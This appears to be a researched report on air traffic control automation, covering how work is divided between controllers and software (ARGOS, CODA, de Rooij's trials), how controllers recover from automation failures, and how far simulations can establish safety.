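A more recent SESAR project, CODA, has combined adaptive automation with division by flight. Its digital assistant takes over flights according to the controller's measured mental state. This could relieve an overloaded controller without asking them to choose which flights to give up. However, the machine could end up handling most flights when traffic is most difficult, and the controller could have to keep track of flights that pass between them. AWARE, also a SESAR project, aims to give a digital assistant its own awareness of the traffic situation.

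Controllers may prefer to set the level of automation themselves. De Rooij cites a 2024 study of 126 professional controllers by Rieth and colleagues that favoured this approach, known as adaptable automation. The US FAA also recommends it over a fixed level because it keeps the operator actively in control. The drawbacks are that choosing a level takes effort and that people tend to keep the interesting work even when the machine would do it better.

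### Maastricht's plan to skip the supervisor

Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre has made division by flight part of its long-term plan. Eurocontrol's *OPS & Automation Strategy* (2019) traces the centre's ARGOS project to the idea of a system that could help someone control traffic between 1 and 3 in the morning. A 2017 study at the centre had raised doubts about whether automating one task at a time would ever lead to full automation. The centre's managers worried about the stage in between, when a machine makes most decisions and people monitor it. They decided to skip that stage by fully automating "basic" traffic first and gradually widening what counts as basic. Controllers would keep the complex traffic, with better tools.

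ARGOS first tries to send each flight straight to its exit point, climb it as soon as possible and bring it down as late as possible, all without causing a conflict. It plans wider gaps between aircraft the further ahead it looks, because predictions become less certain. In 2019 the planned gap was at least 5 nautical miles for current positions, 5.5 miles one minute ahead and 6.5 miles eight minutes ahead. Hendrickx, in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, later gave 6 miles at one minute and 8 miles at eight. The wider margin should make the solutions safer, but it also means that more pairs of flights count as conflicts.

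The plan has levels of its own, whose numbers do not match those in Europe's Master Plan. In the version de Rooij describes, they are as follows:

| ARGOS level | What the machine does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and carries out approved plans by data link | Approves the plan, asks for another or rejects it |
| 2 | Runs the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Runs all the others and can take back any of the machine's |
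| 3 | Runs every flight and gives an alert when one is outside its "comfort zone" | Monitors when asked, or takes back the flight, which returns the system to level 2 |
| 4 | Runs every flight | Nothing |

Only level 2 divides the work by flight. At level 1, the controller checks the machine's plans, and de Rooij objects that this brings back the serial arrangement the centre wanted to avoid. At level 3, the controller waits for an alert, much like the safeguarder in the Master Plan. Maastricht therefore avoids making the controller a supervisor only if it stops at level 2, or if level 3 is reliable enough that the controller can stop watching.

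EUROCONTROL acknowledged in 2019 that the controller would be "barely in the loop" for basic traffic. It argued that controllers already don't follow every aircraft at all times, and that ARGOS would bring them back into the loop when necessary. The first point is true, as de Rooij's observations at Maastricht also suggest. But controllers today have at least accepted each flight themselves, and have usually looked for conflicts when it called in. To help controllers catch up when they are brought back in, an early prototype was designed to answer questions such as why a flight was not climbing yet, or what assumptions a solution was based on.

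There may also be too few basic flights during the day for the plan to save much work unless the machine takes other flights too. About 80 percent of Maastricht's traffic climbs or descends in its airspace. In a 25-minute sample from the busy Brussels sectors, de Rooij found that only 12 of 88 flights needed no change of altitude.

EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* presents ARGOS as the Maastricht centre's vision for its next-generation system. It would propose the best solutions to the controller and carry them out on its own only in certain conditions, such as at night. Parts of the work have already led to new displays. Since 2024, one has shown controllers which combinations of altitude and heading will keep a flight free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, but the controllers still choose the clearance. Meanwhile, the centre's traffic grew 2 percent in 2025 to 1,829,242 flights, the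 most since the pandemic (EUROCONTROL, 2026).

### Which flights do controllers give away?

De Rooij tested the idea behind level 2 with controllers from the centre. Adam Tisza, who was on the centre's staff, worked on both ARGOS and this research, so the research was not independent of the project.

In the first experiment, six controllers each worked alone for 90 minutes in two combined sectors over the Netherlands and Germany, with 15 to 30 aircraft present at any time. They could give any flight to the machine and take it back whenever they liked. The machine kept its own flights apart by changing their altitudes, but could not turn them or send them on shortcuts. If one of its flights came into conflict with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve it.

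Coloured labels suggested whether the controller should keep each flight or delegate it to the machine. The suggestions followed a different rule for each controller. Two rules depended on how much the flight had to climb or descend, and two on which sector it entered first. Another controller's labels suggested keeping every flight, and another's suggested delegating them all.

Five of the six largely ignored the suggestions. Everyone delegated at least half of the traffic at a typical moment, and the machine was responsible for flights for 77 percent of the total flying time. Yet the controllers issued 51 percent of the clearances. They often took a flight for less than a minute, gave it a shortcut that the machine could not give, and then handed it back. They divided the work by task as well as by flight because the machine lacked a skill that they considered important.

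Delegating more flights did not clearly reduce the controllers' workload ratings. The work was easy anyway, because they made no radio calls and the machine handled many of the flights. One controller said they were comfortable just monitoring a fully automated sector. After about an hour, though, the controller began redirecting flights by hand as a "test of the automation", which De Rooij suspected was a sign of boredom.

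Three of the six rejected division by area outright because they thought the choice should depend on the situation. Two saw some use for it when one sector was much busier, and one gave no opinion. The controller who had followed the suggestions was working with this rule, and handed flights over as they crossed from one sector to the other. This controller found single manual flights hard to handle in an otherwise automated area. That is a point in favour of dividing by area, which keeps manual and automated flights apart except near the boundary.

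The experiment had one controller for each rule, so it couldn't show which rule was best, but it did show that people chose differently. De Rooij cites similar results from 1994, when Vanderhaegen and colleagues let controllers choose which aircraft to automate. Some gave the machine every other aircraft, and others decided according to their workload.

### Can software tell which flights are simple?

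If controllers choose the flights themselves, they have another task to do, so De Rooij looked for a way to predict how complex a controller would find a single flight. Fifteen controllers from three groups of sectors each looked at still radar pictures based on real traffic. The researchers added one flight to each picture, 36 in all, and asked the controllers to rate that flight's complexity and mark which other aircraft contributed to it.

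The controllers largely agreed about which flights were very simple or very complex. They mostly marked aircraft that would share the added flight's altitudes and come within 10 nautical miles of it. A flight's complexity therefore seemed to depend mainly on how it interacted with other flights, which explains why altitude change or area alone was a poor guide.

Predicting the ratings was harder. De Rooij trained a statistical model on some controllers' ratings and tested it on the others'. It explained only 16 percent of the variation in the ratings it was tested on, and its most useful predictor was the number of flights with overlapping altitudes. The model is too weak to sort all traffic, but an operational system could give the machine only the clearly simple flights and leave doubtful ones to the controller. This would reduce the controller's work less than sorting every flight correctly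 would.

### The final validation

The last and most realistic experiment compared two ways of dividing flights. Fourteen controllers, with 6 to 33 years of experience, each worked the entire Brussels sector group alone. The traffic came from a Saturday evening in September 2023, when the centre had needed four pairs of controllers to handle it. There were 25 to 35 aircraft at any time, and the machine handled about half of them. A controller working these sectors alone would normally handle up to 20, or 24 at peak moments.

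In the flow-based version, the machine handled flights that would change altitude by less than 5,000 feet, along with Amsterdam's arrivals and departures. In the interaction-based version, de Rooij simulated the traffic beforehand to find pairs of flights that would come close to each other, and assigned each pair either to the machine or to the controller. Every controller worked with each version for 25 minutes, in varying order, and could not reassign flights.

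| | Divided by flow | Divided by interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's share of flights, first 20 minutes | 48% | 45% |
| Controller's share of flights, last 5 minutes | 63% | 46% |
| Average altitude clearances per controller, first 20 minutes | 33 | 41 |
| Alarms for a loss of separation predicted within two minutes | 8 | 0 |
| Controllers who disliked the version "a great deal" | 5 | 0 |

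Nine controllers preferred the interaction-based version, two preferred the flow-based one and three had no preference. Under the interaction-based version, controllers used a measuring tool less often to check one of their flights against one of the machine's, and more often to check two of their own against each other. The division thus kept most potential conflicts within either the controller's flights or the machine's, as de Rooij intended.

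The eight alarms are weaker evidence for dividing the work by interaction than they first appear. They occurred with eight different controllers, but the main cause was the same. The machine brought flights down towards Amsterdam later than the agreements between control centres allow, which put them in the way of a westbound flight. Under the interaction-based version, controllers handled the Amsterdam arrivals and followed the agreements from habit. A machine programmed to follow the agreements might have caused few alarms under either version.

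The effect on workload is also uncertain. Ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when the flow-based version left the controller with more flights. All of that difference came from the group that had worked with the flow-based version first, so practice may partly explain it.

Efficiency hardly differed between the two versions. The flights covered about 13,400 nautical miles in total, and nine controllers saved an average of 4 miles under the interaction-based version, while the other five added 3. The machine was often more efficient than the controller. Among flights that the machine ran in one version and the controller ran in the other, 109 flew further under the controller and 18 flew a shorter distance. In one example, the machine turned the flight towards its exit earlier than most controllers did.

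Neither of the two full simulations included a run in which the controller handled all the traffic unaided, or one in which a machine advised on every flight. They therefore can't show how much dividing the work by flight reduces the controller's workload, or whether it is better than dividing it by function. The controllers also didn't have to deal with radio calls, wind or requests from pilots, and they had only ten minutes of training on how the machine behaved.

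### Who resolves a mixed conflict?

If the controller and the machine each take half the flights, the share of pairs the controller has to think about depends on who resolves mixed conflicts, which are those between one of the controller's flights and one of the machine's. Thirty aircraft make 435 possible pairs. With 15 aircraft each, 105 pairs involve only the controller's flights, 105 involve only the machine's, and 225 are mixed. A controller who has to resolve the mixed conflicts must consider 330 pairs, or 76 percent of the total. If the machine resolves them, the controller's share falls to 24 percent.

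Most of these pairs will never come close, and a good allocation can reduce the number that do. But the calculation shows how much of the saving depends on who handles mixed conflicts. NASA had the same difficulty when it mixed aircraft with and without data link.

De Rooij and colleagues set out three possible arrangements in 2022:

- The controller resolves the conflict, or gives the other flight to the machine as well so that it can resolve the conflict alone.
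- The machine proposes a solution, which goes out either when the controller approves it or unless the controller rejects it in time.
- The machine steers its own flight around the controller's.

Only the controller knows their plan for their own flight, which favours letting them resolve a conflict between that flight and one handled by the machine. But they may know little about the machine's flight. If the machine proposes solutions, the controller has to check them, which brings back the serial arrangement. Having the machine move its own flight would save the most work and make clear who is expected to act. It also resembles the rule that self-separating aircraft had to follow among controlled traffic. However, the route may be longer than necessary because only one of the two aircraft can move.

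The final validation used a particularly awkward rule. The machine flagged a mixed conflict up to eight minutes ahead but left it to the controller, who could move only their own flight. Suppose the machine is handling the eastbound airliner from the earlier example, which has already started its climb, and the controller is handling the northbound one. The best solution may still be to stop the climb at 34,000 feet, but the controller couldn't do that and would have to turn or climb the northbound flight, which is already where it should be.

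The controllers disliked having to work around the machine in this way. They wanted to be able to "nudge" it, for example to start a descent a little earlier. De Rooij concluded that the machine should resolve a mixed conflict itself when its own flight offers an obvious solution, and that controllers should be able to claim conflicts they want to handle. This seems the most workable arrangement, but neither simulation tested it. It would need a clear rule for unclaimed conflicts, since the controller might expect the machine to act while the machine leaves the conflict to the controller.

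### Who takes back the machine's flights?

Controllers in de Rooij's concept are still responsible for the flights assigned to the machine. Almost all the controllers in the experiments thought they should be able to take back any of these flights, but having that authority doesn't ensure that a controller is ready to use it.

All six controllers in the first experiment said they paid less attention to the machine's flights, even though they knew they were responsible for them. They treated these flights much like ones they had already transferred to another sector. An alarm for a mixed conflict surprised one controller because the machine's aircraft had come out of "a sea of blue aircraft" (automated flights were shown in blue). Eye tracking in the final validation also showed that controllers looked mostly at areas with many of their own flights.

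This inattention saves the controller effort, so a system that prevented it would lose much of its purpose. It becomes a problem when the controller has to step in. In de Rooij's experiment with still pictures, the time controllers needed to find conflicts depended mainly on how many flights they had not seen before, and less on the total number. If the machine failed while running 15 aircraft, the controller would have to understand 15 largely unfamiliar flights while still handling 15 others.

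Dividing by flight should still make recovery easier for this controller than for one who had been supervising a machine that ran all 30 flights. The first controller would know half of the traffic well and would have spent the shift detecting and resolving conflicts, so their skills should be fresher. However, de Rooij deliberately left automation failures out of the experiments, so they did not test this.

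Changing the controller's responsibility could also settle the conflict between ignoring a flight and being responsible for it. Hendrickx expects liability under ARGOS to shift from operators to organisations and producers, and from negligence to product defects. A controller not responsible for the machine's flights could reasonably ignore them until an alert. But then the centre could not count that controller's watchfulness as a safeguard when arguing that the system was safe.

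One failure did occur by accident in the final validation. In the flow-based version, one of the machine's flights did not climb as instructed, and a yellow warning appeared in its label. De Rooij did not measure how the controllers responded, but noted that most were surprised and could not immediately tell whether the machine, the pilot or the simulator was at fault.

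## Can a controller take over when the automation fails?

The failed climb in de Rooij's final validation confused controllers who were still handling about half the traffic themselves. Someone supervising a fully automated sector would probably know less about the traffic. Experiments suggest that people can correct a single software mistake if they notice it, but that they often notice late. A complete failure of the automation at twice normal traffic is harder to handle, because even an alert controller would have too many aircraft. Something else has to keep them apart until enough have left.

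### A missed conflict, a bad solution and a complete stop

In the earlier example, the computer might not detect that the eastbound airliner's climb will take it through the northbound flight's altitude. It might detect the conflict but send the eastbound flight towards a third aircraft. Or it might stop working, leaving the controller to keep both airliners and all the other aircraft in the sector apart.

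| Failure | How the controller finds out | What the controller must do | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses a conflict | By searching the traffic, or from a backup alarm | Find the conflict, solve it and instruct the crew | Several minutes if they find it early, about two after a last-minute alarm |
| The software chooses a bad solution | By checking a clearance that may look normal | Block the clearance, or correct it after it has gone out | Up to two minutes to block a new route, up to one to block an emergency turn |
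| The software stops | Usually at once | Learn the traffic and control all of it | None to spare until the traffic thins out |

In NASA's 2012 trial, controllers could block the computer from sending solutions to a particular aircraft until they lifted the block or handed the flight to the next sector. Cabrall and colleagues explain that the screen could show a conflict ten minutes before the predicted loss of separation, and the computer could send a route from eight minutes before. An emergency turn could appear at three minutes and be sent at two. Controllers had less time to block a solution if the software detected the conflict late.

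A missed conflict and a complete stop of the software also test different abilities. The Delft master's thesis *Gamification* (Badea, 2021) cites work from the MINIMA project that distinguishes failing to detect a problem from failing to understand it. Detection is the main difficulty when the software misses a conflict, because the screen may look normal. After a complete stop, the controller knows there is a problem but may not understand the traffic well enough to deal with it.

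### When the software misses one conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers a tool that helped with conflicts in simulated free flight. When the tool was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment the tool was inaccurate, and controllers detected one conflict better without it.

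Controllers who rely on a tool may still be safer with it than without it. In an invented example, unaided controllers miss 5 conflicts in 100. A tool finds 98 of the 100, and controllers who have come to rely on it miss half of the other two. They are now ten times as likely to miss a conflict that the tool has missed, but they miss only 1 in 100 overall. The tool is still worth having, although the remaining miss will look like carelessness to investigators.

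More recent experiments compare different kinds of help. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 Australian students in a simplified sector with about eight aircraft at a time. For half of the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same altitude, and the student decided which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by moving one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same 6 of 30 conflicts.

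Students with the automatic version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the conflicts it missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they fixed. In 12 seconds, the two airliners in the example would get about 2.2 nautical miles closer. That matters little eight minutes before a conflict, but a great deal when an alarm gives only two minutes' warning. Once the students had found a conflict, they only had to click on both aircraft and one of them climbed, but a controller would have to choose a manoeuvre, check it against other traffic and wait for a crew to respond.

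Highlighting does not always leave people better prepared for an automation failure. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 participants highlighting, automatic resolution or both, and made the automation fail only once.

| What the participant had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with automatic resolution alone |
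|---|---|---|
| Both | Automatic resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting alone | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, it helped people notice that the automatic resolution had failed, and they noticed 23.6 seconds faster. But people who had only highlighting, and so resolved every conflict themselves, were the most likely to miss a failure of the highlighting. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied too heavily on the highlights to tell them where to look. Evidently, people can stop searching for conflicts when software does it for them, even if they still make the decisions.

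The students in the other experiment may have avoided this problem because their software failed six times, which gave them reason to search the rest of the screen. People who experienced only one failure had no chance to learn to do this. The result from the single failure is more worrying because in a real control room the first failure might come after years of good service.

Experiencing one failure may not be enough to prepare controllers for the next. In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), a group helped only by colour-coded altitudes could recreate the traffic on its screens far better than three groups with more automation. The researcher expected one failure to make people more cautious, but afterwards the more automated groups still knew less about the traffic and were slower to detect the next failure. Cabrall and colleagues cite research in which people who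 had seen a system fail at easy tasks became less willing to follow its recommendations on harder ones. Both findings could be true, because people might reject more of the computer's advice after a failure without getting any better at finding the conflicts it doesn't flag.

How supervisors use the time that automation frees up may also matter. Jara and Corker (2002), in *Supervisory control*, had 17 controllers monitor free-flight traffic with software that predicted conflicts. When the controllers also had a second task, their workload was higher and there were more violations of separation. Because the second task itself took attention, the experiment provides little evidence about automation in general, but it is evidence against giving supervisors other work during quiet periods.

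### Two planted conflicts at NASA

*Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial in which NASA's Ames team tested urgent conflicts at two and three times normal traffic. A ground computer did the routine work and resolved conflicts it detected well in advance. The researchers also scripted two conflicts that needed a quick response. In some runs TSAFE, the program for emergency turns, helped resolve them, and in others the controllers had to find a solution themselves.

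With TSAFE, controllers tended to add manoeuvres of their own and to move both aircraft, whereas without it they tended to give a single turn or change of altitude and were more likely to move only one aircraft. In the earlier example, TSAFE might turn the eastbound airliner while the controller also stops its climb or moves the northbound flight.

Adding a change of altitude to a turn can be sensible, because the aircraft will still be safe if one of the two manoeuvres comes too late. But every extra manoeuvre needs room, and at three times normal traffic a third aircraft may be in the way. If the controller and the computer choose manoeuvres separately, their instructions can also work against each other. Opposing instructions of this kind contributed to 12 percent of the losses of separation in the three-hour runs at Ames in 2010.

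Homola and colleagues concluded that the air traffic service needs final authority over TSAFE's turns, and that controllers need to know the immediate traffic well to make safe decisions quickly. Authority is of little use without that knowledge, because a controller who has a minute to judge an emergency turn and must first work out which other aircraft are nearby will probably either let the turn go ahead or block it on a guess.

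These conflicts show how people respond to an urgent problem while most of the automation is working, but not how they would cope if all of it stopped.

### When everything stops

Suppose a sector holds 36 aircraft, the reference level in the most automated part of NASA's 2012 trial, and the software stops. Assume each aircraft takes 12 minutes to cross the sector and a controller can safely handle 18 by hand. If the aircraft are evenly spread along their routes, three leave every minute. If neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending traffic, the number left after *t* minutes is 36 − 3*t*.

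| Minutes after the failure | Aircraft | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 630 |
| 2 | 30 | 435 |
| 4 | 24 | 276 |
| 6 | 18 | 153 |

The controller therefore has too many aircraft for six minutes. The excess is greatest at the beginning, when they know the traffic least. If data link has also failed, they have to use the radio, and a 10-second exchange with each of the 36 crews would take the whole six minutes.

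Six minutes is also optimistic. Aircraft keep arriving as fast as they leave while neighbouring controllers are still hearing about the failure, so a two-minute delay in closing the sector extends the overload to eight minutes. The limit of 18 aircraft may also be too high for a controller who has just been interrupted. Cabrall and colleagues put present-day traffic at roughly 13 to 17 aircraft per sector, and getting down to 13 would take about 7 minutes 40 seconds.

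Neighbouring sectors may have lost their software as well. If all five Cleveland sectors in the NASA trial stopped together, an aircraft leaving one would often enter another, so traffic would thin out only as flights left the whole area. If flights took 30 minutes to cross that area, the number of aircraft would take 15 minutes to fall from 180 to 90.

How dangerous those minutes are depends on what else has failed. In Homola's 2007 trial, people resolving conflicts by hand at twice normal traffic averaged 1.81 losses of separation per run. That is far too many, even with software still highlighting every conflict and no other duties to perform. A controller who had also lost conflict detection would first have to find the conflicts among those 630 pairs. Keeping detection running when the program that chooses solutions crashes would therefore help a great deal.

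### Does more automation make failure worse?

Many researchers expect more automation to improve routine work but make failures harder to handle. Griffiths's group calls this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues that combined 18 experiments from several fields. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people knew less about the situation and did worse when they had to take over.

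The drawback seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing or carrying out actions. In air traffic control, that would be the step from warning of a conflict to proposing or sending a clearance.

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is stronger than the evidence that it worsens performance after a failure. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation stopped, and five of those found worse results with more automation. Most of the 18 used students. The meta-analysis also ranked results by statistical significance instead of measuring the size of the effects, so a control centre can't use it to estimate how many seconds or conflicts a higher level of automation would add after a failure.

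More fundamentally, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, such as an industrial plant. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, they hold that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that complex ones behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They would rather study people in complex settings and draw design principles from what they observe.

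Christopher Wickens, who helped develop both the four-function model and the meta-analysis, defended the approach in a reply to Kaber, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. For instance, a designer might need only the warning about software that chooses actions, not an exact ranking of levels.

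This is a reasonable defence of the model as a guide, but it doesn't answer Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt about whether the trade-off appears in realistic work. Answering that would require experiments with experienced staff and realistic failures. The simple version also needs care because it fits the Australian finding of slower responses with automatic resolution, but not the many misses with highlighting alone.

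In air traffic control, the dispute matters most when the software misses a conflict, or stops when traffic is light enough for the controller to handle by hand. At twice that traffic, the controller would be overloaded even if automation had not harmed their awareness or skill.

### Second layers and gradual handovers

According to Cabrall and colleagues, the Joint Planning and Development Office, which Congress set up to develop NextGen, wanted layers of protection that would let the system degrade gradually, including modes that did not rely fully on a person as the backup. In NASA's prototype, TSAFE was one of these layers.

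A second layer is less useful if it tends to fail when the first does. Suppose each of two programs misses one conflict in 1,000. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss one conflict in a million. But if the second program misses a tenth of the conflicts that the first misses, both will miss one in 10,000, or 100 times as many. NASA's two programs could easily share failures in this way when aircraft are climbing or descending, because their paths are then hard to predict.

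A second layer of software can also change how people behave. In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, people with two aids did better than those with only automatic resolution when one aid still worked, but worse when both failed. Because controllers may search less when there is more software, designers can't simply add the controller's chance of catching a mistake to the software's.

A gradual handover would return work to the controller in manageable amounts. NASA's computer already handed over single conflicts when its best solution went beyond set limits. Across a whole sector, the software could keep the level flights for a few minutes while the controller takes over the climbing ones. The software would have to detect a problem and still run part of the traffic, so this approach would not help if it crashed suddenly. Griffiths and colleagues note that their experiment, in which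 participants had to take over a missed conflict completely, simplifies real work, and they recommend testing partial reductions in automated support.

They also looked for signs that someone was about to perform badly, which a system could use to decide when to hand work over. The students rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of fixing a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. The odds also fell as fatigue rose, but improved as trust rose.

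In an earlier experiment by the same group, however, rising trust slowed people down when automatic resolution failed, and workload made no difference. The new experiment did not reproduce the earlier effects of trust and fatigue. A system that handed over work according to such ratings could do so at a bad moment. If the finding on workload holds, the system would also have to avoid giving more work to someone already under strain.

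### Limiting traffic to what a person can recover

A centre could instead refuse to let traffic grow beyond the point from which a controller can recover. In the worked example, that point depends on how long the aircraft will stay apart without further instructions. If the last clearances are safe for *s* minutes, each flight takes *T* minutes to cross and a person can handle *M* aircraft, the most the sector should hold is

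*N* = *M* ÷ (1 − *s*/*T*)

With *M* = 18 and *T* = 12, the limit would be 36 aircraft if clearances stay safe for six minutes and 24 if they stay safe for three. If the neighbours also need a minute to stop the flow, only two of those three minutes help, and the limit drops to 21.

Such a limit would remove much of the reason for automating. NASA hoped to double the traffic, but a limit of 24 would allow only a third more, and a limit of 21 only a sixth more. The plan for AERA to store backup clearances at neighbouring sites was in effect an attempt to lengthen *s*, which is a better approach than asking controllers to be quicker.

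The formula also assumes that *M* stays the same. If controllers lose the skill of handling traffic by hand, *M* falls, and a limit that was safe when the system opened may be too high ten years later.

### Keeping the skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they seldom use, yet automation leaves them to take over in unusual situations, when they need those skills most. A controller might remember every rule and still be too slow at judging a climb or combining two instructions in one call.

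Short experiments can't measure this loss. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment had just spent an hour judging whether pairs of aircraft would conflict, then half an hour practising without automation. Their 12-second delay must have come from something other than lack of recent practice, such as paying less attention to the traffic. A controller who had supervised a computer for years could have both problems.

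Badea tried to keep supervisors in practice during the shift. The idea came from airport security, where software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage so that screeners see threats more often. In the experiment, a computer controlled the real traffic, and some of the 16 participants also had to guide fictional aircraft through it without causing conflicts. The computer sometimes behaved abnormally and eventually failed, and the participants then had to control the traffic themselves.

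Participants given fictional aircraft to steer reported concentrating harder and were better at supervising the computer. They were not significantly better at controlling traffic after the computer failed, and some found the fictional aircraft distracting. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Steering a few extra aircraft may also keep someone alert without preparing them to take over a full sector.

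Fictional aircraft bring their own risks in a working control room. Badea warns that invented threats can add stress, and that people who see many of them may become less sensitive to real ones. A controller could also endanger real aircraft by delaying a clearance to deal with a fictional aircraft.

A less artificial approach would leave controllers some of the real work. Badea cites a study by Mercer and colleagues in which controllers had better situation awareness if they took part in detecting conflicts, even though the computer resolved all of them. Detecting conflicts would keep controllers looking at the traffic, but it would give them no practice at solving conflicts or instructing crews. Dividing traffic by flight would preserve those skills too, but it would mean automating less of the traffic. Neither arrangement would give controllers practice at taking over a full sector without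 warning. They would have to rehearse that in a simulator, with the software stopping at peak traffic.

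## How much can a simulation prove about an automated system?

Controllers can safely rehearse a sudden software failure at peak traffic only in a simulator. Simulator trials can expose a bad system and help researchers compare two ways of working. They can't establish that accidents would be rare enough, because the people and conditions differ from those in service and no trial lasts long enough to measure how often such rare events happen.

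### Who takes part, and what they expect

Control centres can spare few working controllers for a trial, so a problem that affects only some people can easily stay hidden. Suppose one controller in five would trust the computer too much. NASA's 2012 trial had five controllers at the radar positions, and the chance that none of them had this problem would be 0.8⁵, or 33 percent. With the 14 controllers in de Rooij's final validation, the chance would fall to 4 percent. But if the problem affected only one controller in 20, a group of 14 would still include nobody who had it about half the time.

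Students are easier to recruit than controllers. Griffiths and colleagues tested 204 students, enough to detect a 12-second delay, but students haven't built up years of skill that automation could erode. Retired controllers have the experience but may be out of practice. The retired controller who gave up during Homola's 2007 trial might have coped for longer with recent practice, and a controller on duty could not have stopped working as he or she did.

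Short training can bias the results in either direction. De Rooij's participants had ten minutes to learn how the machine behaved, so it probably surprised them more than it would have after a month. But they also had no time to grow complacent. Practice during a trial can also bias the results, as it may have in NASA's 2012 trial, where the stage that controllers rated best always came last.

Failures are also far more common in experiments than in real operations. The software in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment missed 6 of 30 conflicts. If real software missed one in 1,000 and a controller handled 20 conflicts a shift, a miss would occur about once every 50 shifts. That controller would have much less reason to look for misses than the students did, so such experiments may underestimate how late people notice a rare failure.

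People may also behave differently when nobody can get hurt. One of de Rooij's controllers began redirecting flights by hand to test the automation, which they would presumably not do with passengers on board.

Finally, the organisation running a trial has often designed the system it is testing. NASA tested its own software, and a member of Maastricht's staff helped test the idea behind the centre's project. These people understand the system best, but they also choose the traffic and decide which bad results to blame on the simulation. NASA's team blamed the simulation for both losses of separation in the most automated stage of the 2012 trial. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing down, before the first run, the rules for excluding events.

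### Do simulators match real operations?

The least automated stage of NASA's 2012 trial can be roughly compared with real operations, because its tools and traffic were close to those of the time. Each stage covered about 17.5 sector-hours (a sector-hour is one sector worked for one hour), and this one had two losses of separation. At that rate, a country with 100 sectors open for ten hours a day would have almost 42,000 losses a year. The United States has far more sectors, yet the FAA recorded only 681 of the more serious controller errors in 2005.

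Two losses are too few to give a precise rate, but even the lowest rate reasonably consistent with them would mean about 5,000 a year. Part of the gap comes from what the FAA counted. The simulated sectors were also busy throughout, and some simulation pilots each operated several aircraft. The rate of losses in a simulator is therefore a poor guide to the rate in service. Comparisons between simulated conditions are more reliable, as long as the artificial features affect each condition about equally.

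Researchers can check simulated aircraft more directly than simulated work. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a digital twin (a simulation that draws on data from the real system) of the airspace that the London Area Control Centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) compares the twin's predictions with a week of real flights from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model.

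That is a large improvement, but an error of 566 feet a minute would, after two minutes, put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, which exceeds the vertical separation minimum. To allow for such errors, the twin can also generate many plausible descents instead of one best guess. The simulated descent times varied about as much as the real ones, and the two distributions differed by about 32 seconds on average. An automated controller that stays safe across this range has passed a harder test than one tested only with perfect predictions.

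### How many hours without an accident would be enough?

If losses of separation occur independently at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5 percent when *rT* is about 3. So if a trial has no losses, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95 percent level is

*r* = 3 ÷ *T*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If NASA was right to exclude both losses of separation in the most automated stage, that stage had none in 17.5 sector-hours. The upper limit under the rule is still 0.17 losses per sector-hour, or about one every six hours in each sector. If both losses count, the limit rises to 0.36.

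Accidents are much rarer than losses of separation, so testing for them takes many more flight hours. Eurocontrol's safety requirement ESARR 4, from 2001, set a limit of 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight hours, counting only accidents to which air traffic management directly contributes. To show that a system meets this limit, the rule of three requires about 194 million flight hours without such an accident. Even if every sector in NASA's most automated stage had held 36 aircraft throughout, the stage would have provided only 630 flight hours. NASA would have had to repeat it about 300,000 times, running day and night for more than 120 years.

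Real operations would not provide the proof quickly either. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that British controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day. If each aircraft spent an hour in British airspace, the country would need about 66 years to accumulate 194 million hours without an accident. The ESARR 4 limit also covers the whole air traffic system, so a single new tool could account for only part of it.

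It takes far less time to show that a system is not ready than to show that it is. NASA's three-hour runs in 2010 had 42 losses of separation in 96 sector-hours, enough to rule out putting that version into service.

### What fills the gap

No single method can supply the missing evidence, so developers combine several. Eurocontrol's European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM) divides the work into phases. A team defines the problem and the proposed solution, tests whether the solution is feasible, and then tests it in something close to its working environment before industry builds it. Early phases rely on cheaper methods such as expert judgement and simulations without people, while later ones can include human-in-the-loop simulation and trials alongside live traffic. The team gathers the results into a safety case, with similar cases for human performance and for costs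 and benefits.

A risk model divides an accident into steps that researchers can study separately. In an invented example, a conflict occurs once every 10 flight hours. The software misses one conflict in 1,000, the controller fails to catch one in 10 of those, and one in 1,000 of the pairs that nobody separates collides. Multiplying these figures gives one accident in 100 million flight hours, which is within the ESARR 4 limit.

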